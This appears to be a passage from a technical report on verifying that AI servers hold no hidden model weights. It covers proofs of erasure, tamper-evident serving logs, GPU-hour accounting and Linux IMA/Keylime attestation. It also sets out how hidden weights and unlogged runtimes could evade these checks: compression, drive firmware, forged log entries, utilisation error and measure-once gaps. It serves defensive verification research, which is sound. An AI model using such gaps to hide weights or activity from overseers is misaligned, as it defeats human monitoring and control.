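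Bursuc and colleagues' own seed-based protocol makes each block depend on earlier ones. It arranges the calculation as a graph, in which each node v has a value, or label, computed from the labels of the nodes that lead to it (p1 to pd):

label(v) = H(v || label(p1) || ... || label(pd))

A host that has thrown away a label must first recompute the labels it depends on, and the labels those depend on. The verifier sets a time limit for each reply. If the host can compute q hashes within the limit, and recomputing a missing label takes at least γ hashes in a row, the protocol requires

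q < γ

A host that computes 40 million hashes a second can compute 40,000 in a millisecond, so with a one-millisecond time limit, the graph has to ensure chains longer than 40,000 hashes.

The graph needs many long chains, because each challenge concerns one label, which would rarely depend on the long chain if there were only one. The host must also be able to compute the labels in little more space than they will finally occupy, since the proof does not cover any extra working space. Bursuc and colleagues constructed a family of graphs that meets both requirements. In their example, a device with 100 KB of memory tries to keep 6 KB of malware, and 112 challenges reduce its chance of passing to at most one in a thousand. Their prototype, run on a desktop computer, took a quarter of a second to simulate erasing 32 KB, which is about a billionth of the storage in server B.

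That example assumes an attacker who stores information in any form but doesn't guess, either at labels or at inputs to the hash function. Without this assumption, the proof leaves a fraction of the memory uncovered, roughly

(log2 m + log2 q) / w

With one graph covering 30.72 TB, 32-byte labels and the same 40,000 hashes, the gap is about 22 per cent. The proof alone would not rule out server B's file against such an attacker. Labels of 4,096 bytes would reduce the gap to about 0.15 per cent, which is less than the file's share of the disks. Bursuc and colleagues think the attacker who doesn't guess is plausible, and leave closing the gap to future work.

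Many of these proofs assume that a cheating host stores only complete labels, an approach known as pebbling. *When Pebbles Are Not Atomic* (Marszalik, 2026) constructs graphs on which a host that stores combinations of labels can answer random challenges with lower memory use than this assumption allows. The advantage grows with the number of nodes N as N^0.029, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a billion nodes, N^0.029 is only about 1.8 and the logarithmic factors outweigh it, so this construction is unlikely to save memory in practice. The result also doesn't break Bursuc and colleagues' protocol, which uses different graphs and has a proof that already allows for combined labels. But a verifier shouldn't treat a pebbling bound as a guarantee about every way of using memory.

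### Every store at once, with the network cut

Suppose the verifier fills and checks the disks, lets the host clear them, and then fills and checks the host memory. During the disk test, 119 GB of weights could be in memory, and during the memory test they could be back on disk. Both results would be correct, and the weights would still be on the machine. The bound on hidden data therefore comes from the space that is full at the same time:

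hidden data ≤ total capacity − total space filled simultaneously

For this reason, Amodo Design proposes filling all disk and memory before the challenges begin, then requesting blocks from both in an unpredictable order. On an AI server, the memory to fill includes GPU memory. If the data is generated from a seed, the time limit must also be too short for the machine's fastest processor to recompute the requested blocks. Otherwise, a GPU might recompute blocks missing from host memory.

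Some memory will always remain unfilled, because the checking program, drivers and a minimal operating system need space to run. Amodo Design expects this could be less than 1 GiB in total. At half a byte per parameter, 1 GiB could hold a model with about 2 billion parameters, so even a successful test would leave room for a small model.

If the device has network access, another machine could store the verifier's data and supply the answers, or hold the hidden weights until the test is over. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device communicates only with the verifier, and suggest jamming its radio to enforce this. Bursuc and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing an outside accomplice to communicate with the device between challenges, as long as the accomplice is too far away to help within the time limit for a single reply.

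Response time limits work less well in a data centre, where an accomplice may be in the next rack. In one millisecond, a signal can travel about 100 km through optical fibre and back. A much shorter limit is hard to enforce for disks, which need time to find and return a block. Timing also can't detect weights stored on another machine during the test. It is safer to disconnect every network cable, including the one for the server's management interface, and leave only the verifier's link.

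### Reserved areas of solid-state drives

A solid-state drive contains more flash memory than it advertises. Its firmware uses the surplus to replace worn-out cells and rearrange data. The operating system can address only numbered blocks, which the firmware maps to cells. The host can therefore fill the advertised capacity with random data, but not the surplus. If the surplus on server B's disks were 7 per cent, it would be about 2.15 TB, or 18 times the size of the hidden file.

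How much of this space could hide weights depends on how far the compromise reaches. An intruder in the kernel normally cannot address the surplus cells. The cells may still contain remnants of deleted files, but the host cannot load a model from those remnants. An intruder who has replaced the drive's firmware could use the cells and make the drive misreport its capacity.

An investigator can examine the physical drive, comparing its model number with the manufacturer's specifications and verifying its firmware. A specialist laboratory can also read the flash chips directly, but many drives encrypt everything they write, so the laboratory may learn how much flash is in use without learning what it contains. Replacing the drives avoids that problem, but the operator then has to trust the supplier of the new ones, and the firmware in the GPUs, network cards and other components still needs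 a separate check.

Similarly, filling a virtual machine's disk shows nothing about the rest of the physical disk.

### Disguised data inside declared files

A file's name and size do not prove what it contains. Deniable storage encrypts data so that no one without the right key can show that a second set of data exists. This works because encrypted data look random. An investigator who finds 119 GB of random-looking bytes cannot tell from the bytes alone whether they are an encrypted model, an encrypted backup or leftover padding.

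Content hashes answer this for every file whose exact contents the verifier knows in advance. If the approved weights match their reference hash, each bit has its expected value and the file has no room for anything else. The operating system and the runtime can pass the same test. Logs, databases and customers' uploads cannot, since no reference copy exists, and their total size sets a limit on what the verifier can exclude:

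hidden data in declared files ≤ total size of files without a reference

Suppose server B has 20 TB of declared files, of which hashes account for 18 TB. The other 2 TB could hold its undeclared weights 16 times over. The operator can reduce the unaccounted 2 TB by moving customers' data to another machine before the test, but that machine then has the same problem. The operator can also supply the keys so that the verifier can decrypt the files and read them. A file that decrypts to a sensible log is less suspect, though it could still hide small amounts of data.

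A correct hash computed by the host shows that the host can produce the file, not that the file takes up its full size on the disk. Perito and Tsudik describe earlier attestation schemes that failed because a device could compress its legitimate code and use the freed space. If 810 GB of approved weights could be compressed by 15 per cent without loss, this would free about 121 GB, slightly more than the size of server B's hidden file. An investigator who reads the disk on a clean machine would see the compressed copy. A remote verifier can counter the compression by sending the approved weights encrypted, as in Perito and Tsudik's refinement, because encrypted data do not compress.

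Proofs of space resemble proofs of erasure but can't replace them here. Some cryptocurrencies use them to show that a participant has devoted disk space to the system. *Proofs of Catalytic Space* (Pietrzak, 2018) constructs versions in which the same space also stores useful data. In one of them, the prover commits to its data and then XORs each block with a label. It can recover the data later by recomputing the labels and reversing the XOR. The proof correctly shows that the space is in use, but that space also holds a file the prover chose. In a proof of erasure, the verifier determines every expected bit from its own random data or seed, so the host can't choose what the space holds.

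### Compressed weights

The bounds so far are all in bytes, and the size of model that fits in those bytes depends on how far someone can compress it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how far below a quarter of its original size a model can shrink if it does not have to run while compressed. The paper is about theft over a network, but the same ratios apply to storage.

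Brown and colleagues claim compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss. The evidence is strongest at the lower end. They reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.6 per cent. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. To restore the model, they had to train it further on 1 billion tokens of text, about 0.01 per cent of the amount used originally. For the much larger Llama-3-70B, they suggest that 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold compression, may be possible. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of the restored model.

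The table applies these figures to server B's file, on the assumption that it holds 59.5 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Share of 30.72 TB | Challenges for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 119 GB | 0.387% | 1,187 |
| 4 | 29.8 GB | 0.097% | about 4,750 |
| 1.15 (tested on a smaller model) | 8.6 GB | 0.028% | about 16,500 |
| 0.1 (suggested only) | 0.74 GB | 0.0024% | about 190,000 |

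Sampling remains practical here because even 190,000 replies of 4,096 bytes total less than 0.8 GB, which is small compared with the fill. The verifier only has to base the number of challenges on the smallest form of the model that matters, not its usual size.

Compression matters more for the space that the test leaves out. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the 10 GB of writable storage in the earlier allowlist example could hold about 70 billion parameters instead of 20 billion. The whole model in the last row of the table would fit in the 1 GiB that Amodo Design expects to leave unfilled.

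A heavily compressed copy is of little use until someone restores it, which takes training on GPUs and enough space for the full-size model. A verifier who limits free memory and monitors GPU activity after the test can make it hard to restore the copy unnoticed on the same host. Someone could still move the copy to another machine and restore it there.

### Weights elsewhere, and weights that return

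The balance covers only one machine, so a perfect erasure of server B would not affect a copy on server C. To cover server C as well, the verifier would have to apply the balance to every machine within reach, or record the data that passes between them.

An auditor can use network records to show that weights arrived, but not to find a copy that never moves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording hashes of all data entering or leaving a group of AI servers, so that an auditor can later ask to see the data behind a particular hash. It explicitly excludes undeclared computing resources elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) adds that devices for intercepting traffic work only if they cover all, or almost all, communication, so one unmonitored cable would make the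 network records unreliable.

After a successful erasure, weights can also come back much faster than the verifier can repeat the test. At 12.5 GB/s, the speed assumed for the 41-minute fill, 119 GB takes less than 10 seconds to download. The 8.6 GB version takes about 0.7 seconds. Once the server reconnects, the absence claim needs a second balance, this time for traffic:

unexplained arrivals = total data received − data the operator can account for

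The total must be measured outside the host, for instance at a network switch. On a server that keeps its approved weights on a local disk and receives mostly short text prompts, a sudden 119 GB transfer would stand out. If the runtime regularly streams weights from network storage, the same amount could be normal traffic, and the verifier would need hashes of the data to tell an approved model from another. Encryption makes that harder because the meter then records only volume unless someone supplies the keys.

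Network records also don't show a drive that somebody carries into the building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore lists memory wiping, resource accounting, physical monitoring and disconnection from outside networks as additions to a system that relies mainly on network taps. Repeating the erasure at unpredictable times would limit how long weights could stay on the server after being copied back. One 41-minute test a week would take about 0.4 per cent of the server's time, plus the time to restore its software and data, but hidden weights could still be present for several days between tests.

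## Theory: when serving logs can be trusted after a compromise

Hidden weights can return to a server seconds after an erasure test, so an investigator has to rely on records to learn what happened between tests. The most detailed record is the serving log, which the suspect host writes itself. An intruder can delete an entry or alter it, for instance by changing the model's name or the token count, and the runtime can answer a request without logging it. Cryptography can expose alterations and most deletions, but it can't expose requests that were never logged.

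### Linking entries with hashes

A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the earlier ones. If m_i is the text of entry i, the host computes

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || m_i)

and stores h_i beside the entry. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and someone changes the token count in entry 400. The stored h_400 no longer matches the text. Deleting the entry also breaks the chain, because h_401 depends on a hash that is now missing.

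The calculation uses no secret, however, so an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash in it. A verifier can detect this only by comparing the log with a hash saved elsewhere. If another machine holds a copy of h_700, the verifier can detect changes to the first 700 entries but may miss changes to the last 300. A TPM register uses much the same formula, but software can't reset it without a restart, whereas software can overwrite a log file.

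In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain of this kind in a logging system for AI agents. They tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the change to the final entry each time because no later entry could reveal it. It also missed every fork, where a host keeps two valid histories with the same beginning and shows them to different people.

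### Erasing each key after use

Adding a secret key protects entries that are still on the host, provided the intruder can't obtain the key that protected them. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, achieve this by changing the key after every entry. The host and a trusted machine first share a key, A_0. In simplified form, the host then does the following for each entry:

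tag_i = MAC(A_i, h_i)

A_(i+1) = H(A_i)

A message authentication code (MAC) is the keyed hash also used in proofs of erasure. After computing the next key, the host erases the old one. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so a later key doesn't reveal earlier ones. This property is called forward security.

Suppose an intruder takes over the host just after entry 500, when it holds only A_501. The intruder can delete old entries but can't produce valid tags for altered versions of them. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can recompute every key and check every tag.

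From entry 501 onwards, the intruder has the keys and can give false entries valid tags or leave requests out of the log. Schneier and Kelsey consider this the main limitation of their method. An intruder who leaves the old entries alone and keeps adding ordinary ones may give no sign of the takeover, so a valid log can't establish that the machine was sound at any particular time. An intruder could also log a fake attack hours after the real one. An investigator therefore needs other evidence of when the compromise began to decide which entries to believe.

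The protection also depends on the host creating the tag promptly. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that queue records for later processing, which gives a fast intruder time to change them first. The paper's system, Nitro, computes the tag inside the kernel as each event happens. A runtime that writes an entry only when a request finishes would leave a similar gap for requests still in progress.

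Cutting off the end of a log, called truncation, is harder to notice than deleting entries from the middle because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. If the intruder removes entries 451 to 500, the first 450 still pass every check. But without A_451, the intruder can't write a replacement for entry 451, so the log must either stop at 450 or jump to 501. The trusted machine will notice this when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey also have the host write a closing entry at a normal shutdown and then erase the key, so nobody can later forge an earlier ending.

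Some designs lose this protection because of how they store tags. Zhao and colleagues point out that KennyLoggings, an earlier system, kept its tags in readable form next to the entries, so an attacker could shorten the log and present an old tag as the final one. Nitro encrypts its stored tags.

### Copies on another machine

These methods make deletion noticeable but don't prevent it, and the lost entries may be the ones an investigator needs. Schneier and Kelsey say that prevention requires a medium nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They add that a host with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted machine can simply send each entry there as it writes it. Servers in data centres usually have such a connection, so this should be the normal arrangement for an AI host.

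The receiving machine should be append-only, so that it accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones, and have separate administrator accounts, so that an intruder on the host can't log in to it. The loss is then limited to entries the host has not yet sent. If a host handles ten requests a second and sends its entries every five seconds, at most about 50 entries are at risk.

A separate store also makes truncation easier to notice. If the host numbers its entries and sends a short message even when it has no requests, the operator can treat missing messages as a warning. A failed network link would also stop the messages, so the operator still has to find the cause.

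The store's operator could also tamper with the entries, and a public transparency log helps guard against this. It arranges entries in a Merkle tree, the structure of repeated hashes that can also protect a read-only disk, and publishes the top hash, called the root. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of proof in the standard for such logs. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree, and for a million entries it needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged. The log also signs a promise to add each accepted item within a fixed maximum delay.

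With these proofs, anyone who saved an earlier root can catch an operator who removes an entry. People who compare their roots can also detect an operator who has shown them different histories. But a transparency log covers only the entries submitted to it, and the runtime controls what gets submitted.

### Costs and loss windows

Protecting a serving log takes very little time and storage compared with running a large model. In tests on one Apple computer, Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per entry and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. A host that answers ten requests a second would write 864,000 entries a day, or about 442 MB.

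The system groups entries into batches and publishes a 32-byte root for each batch on a public blockchain. An intruder could rewrite a batch before its root is published. Smaller batches shorten this window but cost more, as the table shows for 100,000 entries at one per second. Ethereum is a large public blockchain, and the cheaper option is a secondary network built on it.

| Entries per batch | Time at risk | Cost on secondary network | Cost on Ethereum |
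|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured blockchain computation on a test network but assumed the prices, so the dollar figures are estimates. With published roots, the system exposed every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in their test. They acknowledge that detecting that a log was cut short after a compromise still requires a copy stored off the host.

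Heavy load can cause a server to lose log data even without an intruder. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests on systems that record programs' calls to the kernel. These calls are far more frequent than requests to a language model. QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31 and 98 per cent of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2 per cent. An investigator who finds gaps in a busy server's records should therefore check for overload before suspecting tampering.

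Nitro can still lose its most recent entries. It moves entries between memory buffers every 200 milliseconds and passes them on for storage once a second, so roughly the last 1.2 seconds of entries may exist only in memory. If an intruder erased those entries, the tags would reveal the loss but could not be used to restore them.

### Deciding which entries should exist

Authenticating every entry in a log does not show that the log is complete. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, argue that to judge completeness, a verifier first needs a justified list of the entries that were due, and that a list compiled from the received entries is not enough. Their model classifies a log as complete within a stated scope, incomplete, or unknown. They illustrate the model with constructed cases but did not test it on a running system.

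For an AI host, the list could come from a gateway, a separate machine that passes users' requests to the runtime. Suppose the gateway forwarded 50,000 requests in a day and the verifier finds matching log entries for 49,990. If the verifier has searched everywhere the other ten could be and their deadline has passed, the log is incomplete. If a backup store remains unsearched, the result is unknown. If the ten entries turn up later, the log becomes complete, but the missed deadline stays on record. The missed deadline matters because a compromised host could have written those entries after the fact.

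Even 50,000 matches would only show that the log is complete for requests that came through the gateway. A second runtime with its own network connection would add nothing to the log or the gateway's record, so the two would still agree. Network taps can narrow this gap by recording traffic independently of the host. The verifier can also check GPU time, which any second runtime has to use.

### Accounting for GPU-hours

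Compute accounting applies the logic of the storage balance to processing time. The declared work and the confirmed idle time must add up to what the machine could have done:

unexplained time = total GPU time − logged work − confirmed idle time

Suppose a host has eight GPUs and an investigator examines 24 hours of activity. The total is 8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours. The serving log accounts for 150, and measurements from outside the host confirm that the GPUs were idle for 30. The balance is

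192 − 150 − 30 = 12 GPU-hours, or 6.25 per cent of the total

Twelve GPU-hours could mean one GPU working for 12 hours or all eight working for 90 minutes. They do not necessarily indicate a hidden model. If loading the approved weights takes 20 minutes on all eight GPUs, four restarts would use about 10.7 GPU-hours and leave only 1.3 unexplained. Health checks, warm-up runs, requests that users cancelled after the GPUs had started on them, and clocks that disagree could also explain the discrepancy.

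The idle-time figure has to come from a source the intruder does not control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud providers already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and other purposes. These records are usable now, but each provider's records cover only its own machines, not hardware on customers' premises. Nvidia's H100 GPU has internal operation counters, but they were designed for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari rates them the weakest of three metering designs against a determined adversary. Purpose-built meters inside the chip still require research and development.

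The 150 GPU-hours are the least certain figure, because a serving log records tokens, not GPU-hours. To convert them, the verifier has to estimate how much computation the tokens required and how efficiently the GPUs performed it. Suppose the logged work would take 60 GPU-hours at the chips' theoretical top speed. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation, the share of that speed the GPUs achieved:

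| Assumed utilisation | Logged work | Unexplained time |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 162 GPU-hours | 0 |
| 40% | 150 GPU-hours | 12 GPU-hours |
| 50% | 120 GPU-hours | 42 GPU-hours |

A difference of three percentage points in utilisation is enough to eliminate the remainder. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. An operator can narrow this range by timing the approved model on an identical clean machine.

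A fairly small accounting error could hide a small model. Overestimating the logged work by 4 per cent would hide one that ran on a single GPU for six hours a day, and an error of 0.7 per cent would hide one that ran for one hour a day. Compute accounting is therefore better for putting an upper limit on how much a hidden model could have done than for proving that there wasn't one.

The balance also assumes that the logged work happened. After a compromise, an attacker could add false entries to account for GPU time used for something else, so the verifier has to check the entries, for instance by replaying a sample of outputs on the approved model.

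### The six-layer proposal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, combines records and accounting on a much larger scale. It concerns agreements between states, which would need to confirm that declarations about how AI chips are used are true and that there are no undeclared uses. It proposes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors for quantities such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

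In the chip-based layer, each chip would help build an output history by signing certificates that record which model produced a particular output from a particular input. To expose deletions, the chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued. Each certificate could also record how much computation it covers, so a missing certificate would leave part of the chip's time unexplained. The chip could also restrict its own functions until the verifier confirms receipt of the latest records.

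The proposal offers three methods of accounting from outside the chip. A verifier can assume that the declared work ran efficiently and calculate how long it should have taken. It can estimate the number of operations from power draw. Or it can compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. The efficiency assumption makes it harder to pass off hidden work as slow approved work, but it can cause false alarms. In the example above, an honest operator whose GPUs ran at 37 per cent would appear to have 42 unexplained GPU-hours if the verifier assumed 50 per cent.

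The paper covers activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and warns that smaller deployments could hide within the sensors' margin of error. On 10,000 GPUs, a 6.25 per cent remainder would equal 625 GPUs running continuously. The layers that depend on people are also weak against small deployments, because these need few participants. The paper says that chip features and network taps might work at a smaller scale, but that both will probably remain open to circumvention until substantial research is done. The chips' certificates, like the proposal's memory declarations, are also vulnerable to a compromise of the system software after boot.

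### Storing commitments in place of conversations

Full logging raises a privacy objection. People give language models medical details, trade secrets and unpublished work. A permanent record of every conversation would attract intruders and could also expose this information to the investigators.

The reply is that the log can hold a commitment to each conversation instead of the text. If m is the text and r is a random value, the host computes

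c = H(r || m)

and logs c with the time, model name and token counts. If a verifier later selects that entry, the operator reveals r and m, and the verifier recomputes c. The operator can't substitute a different conversation, because finding one with the same hash is infeasible. The random value matters because without it, someone could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and compare the result with the log.

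Bindschaedler and colleagues take a similar approach. Their log contains hashes and basic details, while the content is stored elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each entry. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives only three keys. This works when the operator cooperates. If a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, whoever receives it can read every entry in that batch.

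Compute accounting needs the token counts but not the text, so the operator has to reveal only a sample of conversations to show that the counts are accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would limit exposure further by having a secured computer examine the sample and release only the result. The operator still has to keep the encrypted content for as long as anyone might want to check it, because without the text a commitment shows only that the host logged something. Times and token counts stay readable and can reveal much about a user's habits.

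## Experiments on finding hidden files and unapproved software in running servers

A second runtime can avoid writing to the serving log, but it still has to start on the host and read weights. On Linux, the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can record both events independently of the runtime if it is configured to do so. It is usually configured to record programs rather than data.

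### How IMA and Keylime check files

When a program opens a file, runs it or maps it into memory, the kernel looks for the first IMA rule that fits. Rules can select files by how a program uses them, which account is using them, the type of file system they are on, or their security label. If the rule requires a measurement, the kernel hashes the whole file, adds the hash and the file's path to a log, and extends TPM register 10 with a hash of the new entry. The first log entry is a combined hash of the boot registers, which ties the log to the preceding boot.

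Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, a guide in the tool's documentation, describes how the verifier checks a host against a policy that lists file paths, their allowed hashes, and any paths to ignore. The verifier regularly requests a quote of register 10, then compares the entries in IMA's list with the policy. If a file is missing from the policy or has the wrong hash, the verifier marks the host as failed. In the guide's example, someone runs an unlisted script from the administrator account, and the verifier reports 781 good entries and one unknown file.

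The same example shows that the verifier stops polling a host once it fails attestation, so the host goes unmonitored after an alarm unless the operator responds quickly. If the list contains an invalid signature, the guide says the machine must restart before it can pass again. An investigator looking for hidden weights should collect evidence from memory before that restart.

The policy can be a weak point. One of Keylime's helper scripts builds it by hashing the files on a running machine. If the operator of server B ran this script after the 119 GB of undeclared weights arrived, and the weights were visible on the file system that the script scans, the policy would approve them. The guide recommends building the policy in a secure environment, ideally on a machine with no network connection.

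### Policies that cover weight files

The guide's sample IMA policy measures programs, shared libraries and kernel modules. It skips logs, temporary files, in-memory file systems and the layered file systems that containers use. A runtime normally reads weights as data, so this policy would not record them, and Server B could use its undeclared file every day and still pass attestation.

The policy would be better at detecting a second runtime if that runtime were a separate program in a place the rules cover. But the approved runtime could load the second set of weights itself, and then no new program would appear in the list.

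To cover weights, the operator needs a rule for files that programs read. How broad the rule is determines which claim it can support:

| Files the rule measures | Records the approved weights? | Records a second weight file? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, libraries and kernel modules | No | No |
| Files with a label reserved for models | Yes | Only if it has the label |
| Files the administrator account reads | Only if the runtime uses that account | Only if that account reads it |
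| Files any account reads, with no exceptions | Yes | Yes, once a program opens it |

A rule for labelled files is enough to show that the approved model is present, but showing that no hidden weights are present requires the broadest rule. Even that rule misses unopened files and weights that arrive over the network and are never saved as files.

Hashing a large file takes time, and IMA has to finish before the program can read any of it. The delay is roughly

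file size / hashing speed

At an assumed 2 GB/s, hashing would take about a minute for server B's file and nearly seven minutes for the 810 GB version of Llama 3.1 405B. At 0.5 GB/s, it would take about 4 and 27 minutes. The larger model already takes 15 to 20 minutes to load in the AWS example, so a slow hash could more than double its start-up time. The kernel doesn't normally hash a file again unless the file changes. A verified read-only volume avoids most of the initial delay, because the kernel checks each block as it reads it.

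*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes Bolted, a system for customers who rent whole physical servers and don't want to rely on the provider's security. In one early experiment, Bolted used Keylime with a fairly broad IMA policy that measured every file the administrator account read. Compiling the Linux kernel under this policy took no noticeable extra time, and the verifier flagged an unlisted script in under a second.

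This is encouraging, but compiling a kernel mostly means reading many small files, which total far less than 119 GB. The test also doesn't show how hard it is to maintain a policy for a busy AI server. A rule that covers every file would record customers' uploads, databases and logs, whose hashes nobody can list in advance. Each entry in the guide's sample list gives a hash and a path but no file size, so an unlisted file of 119 GB looks much like an unlisted file of 1 KB. The verifier would have to get the size from the host or inspect the disk.

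IMA can also block files, and its standard method is to compare a file's hash with a stored one. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the kernel in enforcing mode checks a file's hash when a program reads it and updates the stored hash after a program writes to it, including for new files. Stored hashes therefore help against someone who alters the disk while the server is off, but a weight file written while the server is running can get a matching hash through the normal update.

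Signatures close this gap if the signing key is stored off the host. But as Keylime points out, a signature shows that a file came from a trusted source and doesn't prevent someone from renaming the file or substituting an older signed version. If an operator signs all its models with one key, a valid signature can't show that the host loaded the model approved for it.

### False alarms after system updates

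*Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (2025), by Ruffin, Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois and IBM, is a case study of how the attestation tool Keylime performs in practice. According to the summary in *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), the experiments showed that unexpected operating-system updates can make a healthy machine fail attestation. The researchers also identified five weaknesses that can let an attack go undetected.

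An update replaces approved files with new ones, and until someone adds the new hashes, the verifier can't distinguish the update from tampering. If staff approve the new entries in bulk, they could also approve an undeclared weight file.

One solution is to generate the policy automatically as updates come out. Sasaki and colleagues say this mitigates the problems the case study found, although the method still relies on continuous online monitoring. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) proposes changing the updates instead. Its software repository processes each package so that installing it changes the system in a predictable way, which the verifier can check. The paper claims this removes the risk of false alarms. That can only apply to software from the repository, so customers' files and newly trained models would still need to be handled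 separately.

In an article by Peters and Almasi (2021), of Red Hat and IBM, Almasi says IBM's cloud uses Keylime to attest the firmware and operating system during boot. Every machine has to pass before it can run customers' work, and the checks continue afterwards. Early boot is easier to attest, so success there is weak evidence that the same approach would work for every data file on a server.

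### Files that IMA records only once

In February 2025, Nicholas Wang (2025), a researcher at the University of Illinois, wrote to IMA's maintainers on a public mailing list about several gaps in its coverage. His group had been testing IMA and Keylime in a simulated deployment.

The first gap is that IMA normally records an unchanged file only once per boot, even if a program uses it again. The entry gives the file's path at the time, which may be out of date if someone has since moved the file. This matters most when Keylime's policy ignores some locations, because the verifier may have ignored the only entry the file will produce before the next restart.

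Mimi Zohar, one of the maintainers, replied that an update normally creates a new file, which IMA measures when a program first opens it. Wang agreed, but said that in his group's tests IMA recorded an old version and then its replacement, and added no third entry when the old version was later restored at the same path. Zohar said developers had discussed making measurements expire after a set time, but nobody had submitted the code, and she welcomed a contribution.

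For hidden weights, the effect depends on the claim being checked. If a policy covers every file without exception, one entry for an undeclared model is enough to disprove a claim that there are none, even though later uses leave no trace. The serving log is harder to check. If IMA's list shows that the host opened model A at 9:00 and model B at 10:00, the host might have used B for one minute or for the rest of the day, so the list can't confirm a log that says the host went back to A.

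Sasaki and colleagues' own system, PRA-TLS, takes a new measurement each time an application calls a protected area of the processor. This raised the median connection setup time to 1.3 seconds, from about 3 milliseconds for an ordinary secure connection. PRA-TLS hashes only the application's code, and hashing 119 GB of weights as well would add about a minute each time at 2 GB/s. PRA-TLS also assumes that nobody has altered the kernel since boot.

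The other gap Wang raised is that IMA measures a script when a user runs it directly, but if the user runs it through an interpreter such as Python, a policy for programs may measure only the interpreter. Many AI runtimes, including vLLM, are largely written in Python, so an entry for an approved interpreter may show little about what a server is running.

Wang suspected that measuring every file a program reads would solve this, but with an "unbearable" loss of performance. He gave no measurements, and the Bolted test suggests that the loss can be small for some workloads. He may be right about a server that constantly reads large data files, but neither group tested one.

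The maintainers said that Linux 6.14 would soon include a way for an interpreter to check with the kernel whether it may run a script, and that IMA can record the script when this happens. Each interpreter has to be modified to make this check, so the operator needs to confirm that the installed version of Python does so. This would help identify an unapproved runtime, but weights are not scripts and would still need a separate rule.

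### What TPM-Attest caught and missed

*TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026) tested the boundary between files and memory more directly. The system is meant to stop cheating in online games on Linux. Before a game can join a session, the player's computer has to send a TPM quote and its IMA list to a server, which compares them with approved values. As with a compromised AI host, the person with the administrator account may be trying to deceive the verifier.

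Gedela and Yaswanth ran 500 sessions on one desktop computer, 100 for each of five kinds of tampering: replacing a program, cutting the IMA list short, duplicating entries in it, resending an old report, and using a software imitation of a TPM. The server rejected all 500. Repeating each test 100 times mainly shows that the check works consistently, not that it would catch 100 different attacks. The paper also doesn't report how often the system rejects honest players.

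A smaller test is more informative about hidden weights. Of six attacks on a demonstration game, the system blocked the four that changed files, reports or the TPM, all within about 15 seconds. It missed the two that changed a running program's memory. Gedela and Yaswanth had predicted this, because IMA measures files as they load and doesn't examine memory afterwards.

The same limit applies to weights that a runtime streams from network storage. Gedela and Yaswanth recommend Linux's lockdown mode, which restricts what even an administrator can do to the kernel and to other programs' memory. Lockdown makes it harder to interfere with an approved runtime but does not give the verifier a list of what the runtime has received.

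Timing could also become a problem with a broader policy. With about 8,000 entries in the IMA list, the first check took 15 seconds, including 12.2 seconds to read the list and build a hash tree from it. Later checks took about 3 seconds because the system reused earlier work. If that 12.2 seconds grows in proportion to the list, 100,000 entries would take about two and a half minutes the first time. That delay is acceptable for an AI server that runs for weeks, but less so for a player waiting to start a game.

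*PDRIMA* (2025) reviews two decades of work on IMA, including versions adapted for containers and one that measures text files the original doesn't cover. It concludes that these improvements still depend on a correct kernel. A verifier who suspects the kernel therefore needs another way to inspect the files.

### Comparing two lists of files

Cross-view comparison checks for differences between two lists of the same machine's files. The running system produces one list through the ordinary calls that programs use, and the other comes from a source that the suspected software is less able to control. If a file is on the disk but missing from the running system's list, something may be hiding it.

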